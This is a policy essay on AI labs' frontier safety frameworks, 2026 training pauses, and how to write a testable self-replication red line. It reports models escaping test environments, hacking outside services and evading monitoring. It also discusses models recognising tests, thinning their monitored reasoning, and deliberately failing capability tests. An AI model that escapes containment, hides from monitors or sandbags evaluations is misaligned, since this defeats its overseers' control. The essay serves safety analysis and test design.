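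### Later revisions, and a delay in November

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The changes included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed in August.

The Roadmap has at least given outsiders some dates to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, though it judged its own result. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,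 2027* (2026), Anthropic also promised in its October Roadmap to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

In November, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary written by an AI. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, version 3.0 called for more work on the Roadmap rather than a stop.

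Anthropic then delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

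Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

This looks rather like the halt that Anthropic had abandoned in February, because training waits until the weights are more secure. But Anthropic presented this one as a voluntary choice and published no list of conditions for starting again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier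 Essay* that he saw no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that moment.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. But the post also gives one piece of evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the company's weights from theft. Evaluators working inside Anthropic might also be able to confirm the dates, although Mowshowitz says developers are not giving such evaluators all the access they promised.

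It is debatable whether the delay was a big enough sacrifice to prove Mowshowitz wrong, since he didn't say how long a pause would have to last. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds were due to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

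Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. This was a delay in release, and it began around the time Anthropic was removing its promise to pause.

The November essay also introduced a small stopping rule, which Amodei calls an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. The wait begins and ends without anyone having to judge the risk, but Anthropic decides which research is exempt.

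### OpenAI's Astra, from August to September

OpenAI was already dealing with an incident when its threshold became relevant. In July, its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra, a more capable model still in development, was not involved.

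OpenAI paused some of its work in late July and early August. Straight after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and disclosed that pause on 18 August.

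On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was introducing isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. It paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

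By **18 August**, some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard, but a significant amount remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. It had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and testing. OpenAI said the new requirements had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

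**On 28 August**, OpenAI restarted the large run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It had also gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-defended operating system. In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

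**3 September.** OpenAI began the rollout, 27 days after it had first said that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI supported its judgement of the safeguards with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the runs that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did.

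The improvement over Sol is large, but the model still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, leaving those to OpenAI's other safeguards. The second result is an encouraging sign about Astra's tendencies, though Astra may have detected that it was being tested.

None of these posts reports a test of self-replication. But the case is the closest thing to a trial of the self-replication line, because OpenAI's framework uses its cybersecurity thresholds to cover a model that copies itself by hacking.

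### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention this requirement. The September post is milder, saying that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release".

OpenAI arguably followed its rule to the letter. It applies when a model reaches Critical, and in August the company had said only that it couldn't rule this out. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had specified the safeguards and put them in place, so it had met the condition for ending a halt before the halt could begin. On this view, the rule never required OpenAI to stop anything, and all the pauses in August were extra caution.

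Another reading is that OpenAI softened the halt into a rule that it would pause and then judge whether to continue. From 7 August it was worried enough to require stricter security for Astra, but it kept developing the model wherever it judged conditions good enough. It worked out the new requirements during the slowdown and then decided for itself that it had met them. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that this was not a development freeze and that most research, product work and deployment continued.

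The two readings agree on what OpenAI did but differ on whether a model reaches Critical when it gains the ability or when its developer announces it. A model has an ability before anyone confirms it, and OpenAI's own framework treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the halt exists to protect people while a dangerous model is in development, it should start once the developer has serious grounds for suspicion. By that standard, OpenAI softened the rule, even if it didn't breach the wording.

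A literal halt might not have achieved more, however. The framework requires only that the company specify adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had defined at least some of its stronger security requirements by 18 August. It could perhaps have claimed that a halt beginning on 7 August was over by then. OpenAI did more than the framework required for its largest run, keeping it on hold until 28 August and waiting until the requirements were in place.

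### The September pause

Another failure came soon after the restart. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused both training and internal use of its most capable models. The August pauses had not covered internal use.

The pause lasted 11 days, so it began on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The incident shows that the August security work left a gap somewhere in the research systems. It doesn't show that the restart was a mistake, because OpenAI hasn't said that the model came from that run.

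OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. In the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in its own services. The agents used these to escape, move between systems, reach the live internet and find ways to communicate that the company had meant to block. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

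Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In those three weeks, outsiders couldn't know whether the pause was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

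The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. A framework based only on capability could easily have missed this problem, because the concern was the newer model's behaviour.

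### Stops caused by thresholds and by incidents

Some of the year's stops had more than one cause. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for its slowdown, and it told Axios that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The September post links the two-week training pause to the incident.

| Stop or delay | What led to it | What stopped | How it ended |
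|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Anthropic's own decision | Release of Mythos | Anthropic ended it after about four months |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Incident | Research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | OpenAI cleared each type of work separately |
| OpenAI, two weeks in July or August | Incident | Some frontier training | OpenAI had strengthened its research systems |
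| OpenAI, from 7 August | Threshold: Astra might be Critical | Astra work below the new security standard | Work resumed as it met the standard |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Incident and threshold | Largest reinforcement learning run | New requirements were in place |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Incident | Training and internal use of frontier models | OpenAI had repaired the flaws it found |
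| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Poor behaviour in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release date known |
| Anthropic, November to January | A higher standard that Anthropic set itself | Pretraining of the next model | Planned for January 2027 |

Only the partial pause on Astra clearly began with a capability threshold. The broadest stop of the year, in September, followed an incident. Companies may find incidents easier to act on because nobody has to argue about whether one has happened. By contrast, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical.

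Incidents are a bad trigger for a pause at self-replication, though. In July and September, OpenAI could still shut down the models that had escaped their test environments because they were running on its own computers, but it could not have shut down copies running elsewhere.

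## Does the lack of clear red lines make a framework weak?

Critics argue that a framework is weak if nothing in it forces the company to stop. Without a red line, someone has to judge whether a dangerous model's risk is acceptable, and that person usually works for the company and gains if work continues. The judgement also comes late, when the company has already spent money on the model and rivals are close behind. Outsiders who see work continue can't tell whether the company has broken its policy or applied it. Because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" have no fixed meaning, the company can interpret the same threshold more generously for each new model.

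In March 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a later revision might reach the full threshold. Google sped up its work on safeguards in response. But Newman and colleagues call it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

A threshold can also become vaguer when a company revises its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, a model reached one AI research threshold if it could substantially accelerate progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 dropped the number and refers only to "historical rates". Whoever applies the threshold now has to decide whether a doubling is substantial and which years to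 compare it with.

### Why people abandon a plan that was best in advance

The main theoretical argument for fixed rules comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a policymaker who always does what is best at the time can get worse results than one who follows a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never build levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

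The mathematics is short. Suppose that people make a choice *x*₁ now and another, *x*₂, later. The policymaker will choose a policy *π*₂ in the later period and wants to make some measure of welfare, *S*, as large as possible. Choosing *π*₂ in advance means counting its direct effect on *S*, its effect through *x*₂, and its effect through *x*₁, since people act now on what they expect. By the later period, *x*₁ is in the past, so a policymaker who decides afresh leaves out this term:

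(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The original plan is still best later only if this term is zero. That happens if people's early choices didn't depend on the policy they expected, or if those choices didn't affect welfare.

In an AI company, *x*₁ could be how much security the managers build before a large training run, and *π*₂ could be whether the company stops the run if the model can replicate itself. Managers who expect the company to waive the stop will build the product first and the security later. When the model passes the self-replication test, the stop will then be longer and more expensive because the security still has to be built, so waiving it looks sensible.

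Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because the problem arises even without a greedy despot, when all households have identical tastes. It would therefore affect an AI company whose executives cared only about the public good. Real executives also have a financial interest in continuing, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

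However, if nobody prepares, joins the company or holds back a law because of the promised stop, an impartial judge deciding later with better information could achieve everything the early promise does.

### Illustration 3: a promise to stop (invented numbers)

Suppose Dana runs an AI company. In January she publishes a red line that commits the company to halt training if a model passes a self-replication test, and not to resume until listed security measures are in place. The promise is worth $300 million to the company because good engineers join, cautious customers sign contracts and a legislator withdraws a strict bill. Dana thinks there is a 25% chance that a model will pass the test.

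Eighteen months later, one does. The halt would cost $400 million. If Dana carries on, she expects an escape to cost the company $150 million on average, so breaking the promise saves $250 million. The engineers have already joined and the bill has failed, so the $300 million no longer affects her decision.

In January, the promise was worth 300 − 0.25 × 250 = $237.5 million to the company, even if Dana kept it. Now keeping it costs $250 million, although neither her aims nor her estimates have changed. If everyone had foreseen that she would give way, the company would never have received the $300 million. Dana would therefore have been better off in January if she could have bound herself to the promise. Kydland and Prescott suggest that, for the same reason, a ruling majority might want a constitution that limits its own power.

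If Dana's framework has a red line, she has to break the rule or amend it to continue past that line. If the framework instead lets her continue when the risk is "acceptable", she only has to sign a risk assessment. Her testers say the test network was easier than the real internet, her head of security is fairly sure that monitoring would catch a copy leaving, and a rival is about to release a similar model. Dana may sincerely conclude that the risk is acceptable, and nobody outside could show that she had broken her policy.

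These figures leave out the damage to Dana's reputation. If an open breach would cost the company more than $250 million in lost trust, she keeps the promise even though no court would enforce it. This is a reason to write a clear line, because everyone can see when it is broken. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules for policymakers partly for the same reason.

They also leave out the harm to everyone else. Suppose continuing the training run has a 2% chance of leading to an escape that does $100 billion of damage, or $2 billion on average. The company would pay only a small part of that. An official who counted all of it would stop the run at once, with or without a red line.

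### What it costs to decide in advance

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and the court then has to decide.

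Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise self-replication threshold costs $10 million to research and $0.5 million each time a tester applies it. An "acceptable risk" standard costs $1 million to write and $2 million per case, since every case needs a fresh investigation. The total costs are equal at six cases, and the precise threshold is cheaper after that. A company that writes a threshold for its own use might apply it to only a few models before replacing it. If a dozen developers shared the threshold, they could pass six cases within a year.

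People find it easier to follow a rule they can read beforehand than a standard whose meaning becomes clear only later. An engineer planning next year's security can work towards a listed requirement, but she has little to work from if the requirement is "whatever the panel thinks sufficient".

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. A rule can have many conditions and exceptions, so a red line doesn't have to be crude. If it stops harmless work because it is too simple, a better-informed drafter may be able to add the missing conditions.

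### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed published rating comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions, with each of these four areas weighted equally. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

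One criterion is whether the company will put development on hold if it can't achieve the safeguards it needs. Four companies scored 50%, and none scored higher. OpenAI's instruction to halt earned half marks because it doesn't cover models already released. Anthropic lost marks for weaker language about release, and Meta for its "uniquely enable" condition. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable".

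| Company | Overall score | Putting development on hold | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 50% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% or less | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% or less | 10% |

A clear red line isn't enough for a good overall score. Magic came third from last, despite its mechanical trigger and its separate entry for self-replication. Meta and xAI share the top mark for putting development on hold but fall below the median of 20% for governance.

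The ratings are weaker evidence against judgement than they first appear. Stelling and colleagues deliberately score "we may consider" lower than "we will", so their results can't show independently that discretion makes companies less safe. They also score whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. Half marks for xAI's clause seem generous, since the company could do nothing and still comply. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

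Anthropic's scores are for the version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Anthropic still had the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+ with 2.66 points, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. A company can lead the index after giving up its promise to pause because the grades combine six areas, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

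The institute finds that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Only the lack of thresholds concerns where to draw a line.

### The case for leaving room for judgement

A strict line gives a developer a reason not to find out that a model has crossed it. Suppose Dana's testers suspect that a model can replicate itself but need another week to be sure. If a positive result means a $400 million halt, she has a strong reason to delay the test, allow the model fewer attempts or call the conditions unrealistic. She has much less reason to do so if the result means $20 million of extra monitoring. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for dropping its own rule.

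Two announcements from 2025 fit the argument. Google disclosed the Gemini warning when the consequence was more work on safeguards. In May, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 even though, according to Newman and colleagues, it had not concluded that the model posed major new risks. Neither announcement required anyone to stop work. But both companies might have made the same announcements under a stricter rule. OpenAI's framework still contained an instruction to halt when the company disclosed in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical.

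The incentive to overlook warning signs depends on how much the response would burden the company, so expensive safeguards can create it without any red line. It also depends on who runs the test, because an outside tester who loses nothing from a halt has no such incentive. The objection is therefore strong when a company decides for itself whether it has crossed a red line, but much weaker when someone else checks.

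Another argument is that the people who drew the early lines knew very little. Anthropic had to replace its first autonomy tests, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for setting risk limits may not yet exist. In their ratings, measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%. This is a practical problem for a halt at self-replication, because developers have few safeguards they could name as the condition for resuming. Cohere's framework omits self-replication on the grounds that research on its likelihood is still immature.

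But ignorance can also be a reason to prefer a fixed rule. Kydland and Prescott thought that until economists had a tested theory of business cycles, governments should avoid active intervention and keep to simple, steady policies. A panel that meets in a crisis may know little more than the people who wrote the rule, and it has less time. Ignorance is a reason to keep to a safe default, but people disagree about whether the safe default for a possibly dangerous model is to stop training or to continue. Stopping looks safer if escaped copies might be impossible to recall.

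Red lines can also stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A sensible panel could correct some of these errors, but how much this helps depends on which errors the panel itself makes.

### Illustration 4: a line with and without a panel (invented numbers)

Suppose developers test 100 models over several years, and five are dangerous. The test flags four of the dangerous models and ten of the harmless ones. Each halt costs $200 million, and each dangerous model that continues does $2 billion of damage on average. Under a red line, developers halt all 14 flagged models. Under a graduated response, a panel reviews the 14 and lets some continue.

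| Treatment of the 14 flagged models | Cost of halts | Dangerous models that continue | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stop | $2.8 billion | 1 | $2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Panel clears 8 harmless models | $1.2 billion | 1 | $2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Panel clears 8 harmless and 1 dangerous | $1 billion | 2 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Panel clears 8 harmless and 2 dangerous | $0.8 billion | 3 | $6 billion | $6.8 billion |

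A panel that never clears a dangerous model saves $1.6 billion, but clearing even one makes the panel slightly worse than the red line. The case for judgement therefore depends on having judges who are careful and independent, rather than people who want the model finished.

The line and the panel both miss the fifth dangerous model because the test doesn't flag it. Defenders of judgement often say that experts can notice dangers no drafter foresaw, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, though no threshold required it. But someone has to be looking for such dangers. In Stelling and colleagues' ratings, nine of the twelve companies scored zero for processes to identify unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a dedicated workstream for new kinds of risk, which suggests that companies could do more. Most have so far kept the freedom to rely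 on judgement without committing to the search for unknown risks that would justify it.

Finally, Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit its constraints "than to keep commitments that won't be followed in practice". A false promise can leave the public less safe if it displaces a stronger safeguard. Suppose Dana's red line has a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous model and, because of it, the legislator dropped a bill that would have had a 50% chance.

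This is a good reason for a company to withdraw a promise it expects to break, but withdrawing the promise doesn't make the model any less dangerous. Nor is it a reason to reject a rule that the company can't waive. A clear promise can be useful even if the company later abandons it, because people can see what they have lost. For example, critics could say exactly what Anthropic gave up in February 2026. Google DeepMind's change from a specific rate of progress to "historical rates" is much harder to protest against.

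### Missing lines and missing enforcement

A framework without clear red lines is weaker in some ways. Outsiders can't predict what the company will do or show that it has broken its commitments, and managers have less reason to prepare for a stop. But even perfect red lines wouldn't fix every weakness. The people deciding whether to stop would still gain from continuing, they could avoid the tests that would trigger a halt, and the company could change the framework.

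Dana's decision comes out differently depending on which is missing:

| | No outside enforcement | An independent body can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| **No red line** | Dana signs a risk assessment and continues, and nobody can prove her wrong | The body probably stops the run, but nobody could have planned for its decision |
| **Red line** | Dana can still continue, but she has to break or rewrite the rule | The run stops, and Dana's managers have probably prepared for it |

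xAI's framework shows how little a line may achieve without enforcement. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. The month before, according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Since the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI broke no final commitment. But a company that can delete a line after building a model that crosses it has not really bound itself.

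Outside checks can make up for some missing red lines. Stelling and colleagues accept that an auditor who verifies what a company does can hold it to account even if its public promises are loose, and they gave credit for this on some criteria. But such checks were limited in the frameworks they rated. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed, but seven scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic's version 2.2 provided for outside reviews, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, but it is part of the company.

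Laws have begun to provide some enforcement. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The maximum fine for one violation would be 0.25% of what Dana's halt would cost, so it would hardly affect her decision unless the publicity also hurt her. A vague framework further weakens the law, because an official can't easily prove that a company misjudged an "acceptable" risk. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Kydland and Prescott suggested that legislators could set policy rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. The same delay for changes to safety frameworks would prevent a developer from rewriting a red line to suit a model that had just crossed it.

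## How could a red line be written so that it can be applied?

Almost anyone can support "no self-replication without human authorisation", because the phrase doesn't specify what a model would have to do to cross the line. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, lists a similar ban: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit systems capable of replicating without explicit human authorisation. One critic of the call objected that hardly any of its examples were red or clear. On replication, the critic argued that models keep getting better at the tests and no particular score stands out as the place to stop.

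The complaint is fair by the World Economic Forum contributors' own standards. They want a red line to be measurable, to ban something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. There is no agreed way to measure unauthorised replication, and some of it is harmless. A ban on replication itself also comes too late if nobody can recall the copy. A stopping rule needs a test that evaluators can run while the developer still controls the model.

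### From a slogan to a test

Here is one way to rewrite the line. The numbers are invented, and a real drafter would have to defend each of them.

| Part | Rewritten line |
|---|---|
| Task | The model gets a copy of itself running on another machine. The copy lasts three days, survives a clean-up by standard security software and starts a further copy, all without human help |
| Conditions of the test | The model has its own weights and the best tools the testers can find, but no password to any other machine. The targets have current security updates. Each attempt takes place on a different network |
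| Success rate | The tester must be able to rule out a success rate of 5% or more, which allows at most 8 successes in 300 attempts |
| Safety margin | A yellow line at 2%, which the model crosses with 2 successes in 300. Tests take place monthly during training |
| Tester | An outside organisation that the developer cannot dismiss |
| What stops | Training of the model and all use of it with tools, except for tests and security work in isolation |
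| Resumption condition | At least 60 days have passed, and independent reviewers have confirmed the evidence on a list written in advance |

The rewritten line leaves out authorisation. In a test, people tell the model to replicate, so every copy is authorised. The test measures whether the model can replicate without their help.

The test gives the model its own weights because a thief or a configuration error could put them within its reach, even though no published test shows a leading closed model stealing them. A test that relied on the developer's security would also go out of date whenever that security changed. The developer can present its security as evidence when it asks to restart.

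In other ways, the task is harder than those in most published experiments. The models in the 2024 Fudan study didn't have to break into anything, so their results wouldn't count. Results from attacks on machines that researchers had left open or made vulnerable on purpose wouldn't count either.

Any limit, including 5%, will be somewhat arbitrary, but it has to be public before the test. A model with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, compared with about 18% for a model with a 1% success rate. A drafter who expects escaped models to get many unnoticed attempts should therefore choose a lower limit.

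*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test frontier models. An outside tester matters because the developer loses money if its model crosses the line. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. A count of successes is harder to manipulate than a report, though a tester friendly to the developer could still keep the count low by choosing unusually difficult networks.

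Crossing a line could trigger a response short of a full stop. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss thresholds for automated AI research. They would give a company that passed one incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of such a slowdown would outweigh the downsides. For self-replication, this response would leave a dangerous model running, so it would suit a yellow line better than a red one.

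The first version of a red line will contain mistakes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' if-then commitments, which are often vague and thinly justified, to an early version of a product that is released quickly and then improved. He thinks critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. Revising the details of a test this way works, provided a developer can't rewrite the test for a model that has just crossed the line. To prevent that, revisions could apply only from the next model onwards.

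### How many trials are enough?

A model that fails to replicate ten times in a row may still have a success rate of about one in four. If it succeeds in each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a value of *p* with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less. For ten attempts, (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 when *p* is about 0.26, so ten failures rule out only success rates of about 26% or more.

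To rule out a rate of 5%, testers need 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so they need 59 attempts.

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The testers can still rule out a 5% success rate after one success, but they need 93 attempts in total, or 124 if there are two successes.

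The wording of the rule determines what happens when test results are inconclusive. Under "halt unless ruled out", the developer stops unless the tests exclude a success rate of 5% or more. Under "halt if shown", it stops only if the tests demonstrate a rate above 5%. If a model succeeded in one to six of 59 attempts, the developer would have to halt under the first wording but could continue under the second, which requires at least seven successes for a halt.

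| Model's true success rate | Chance of a halt under "halt unless ruled out" | Chance of a halt under "halt if shown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 45% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 3% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 38% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 96% |

"Halt if shown" rewards a developer for testing little. With ten attempts, it takes three successes to show a rate above 5%, and a model with a true rate of 20% would succeed three or more times only about 32% of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases, the developer could continue and truthfully say that nobody had shown the model to be over the line.

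"Halt unless ruled out" has the opposite problem. Ten attempts can never rule out a 5% success rate, so even a model that couldn't replicate at all would trigger a halt. With 59 attempts, a model with a true rate of only 1% still has a 45% chance of being halted. The developer can fix this by running more attempts. With 300, the tester can allow up to eight successes and still rule out 5%, and a model with a true rate of 1% passes more than 99% of the time. This wording is the better choice for the red line because it gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly.

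Running 300 attempts may be practical. In the Palisade experiments, one replication took an hour at most. The rewritten task takes longer because the copies have to survive for three days, but the attempts can run at the same time.

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose testers make 60 attempts on only six networks, and the model always gets the same result on the same network. The testers then have only six independent results. If the model fails every time, they can rule out only success rates above about 39%, rather than those above 5%. The rewritten line therefore requires a different network for each attempt.

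### What can spoil the test

A test may understate what a model can do. In Anthropic's October study, one model succeeded at setting up on new hardware only about half as often without the notes from earlier copies. The red line therefore has to specify what help the model gets during testing, and an outside team should be able to try to improve on the score.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, Astra wrote much less there. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist,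 Jakub Pachocki, forecasts that models will become even more aware of tests.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this undermines tests of its inclinations more than tests of its ability. In a test of ability, the testers openly tell the model to replicate, so its knowing about the test does no harm in itself. The danger is that the model will fail on purpose.

Suppose a model could replicate in 5% of attempts, but it recognises half of the attempts as tests and deliberately fails those. Its measured rate would be about 2.5%. If it tried every time, it would have a 97% chance of at least nine successes in 300 attempts, which is enough to trigger a halt. With the deliberate failures, the chance of a halt falls to about 34%. If it recognised every test, it would never trigger a halt, however many attempts the testers made.

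A success in such a test is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working copy of itself. To check for hiding, testers can give the model an unrelated task of similar difficulty, such as installing a database on an unfamiliar machine and keeping it running. A model that does this easily but never installs itself deserves suspicion. The tester could then declare the test void, and under "halt unless ruled out" a void test would not be grounds for continuing. This check won't catch a model that underperforms on both tasks, so testers should also train the model directly on replication and see whether its score jumps.

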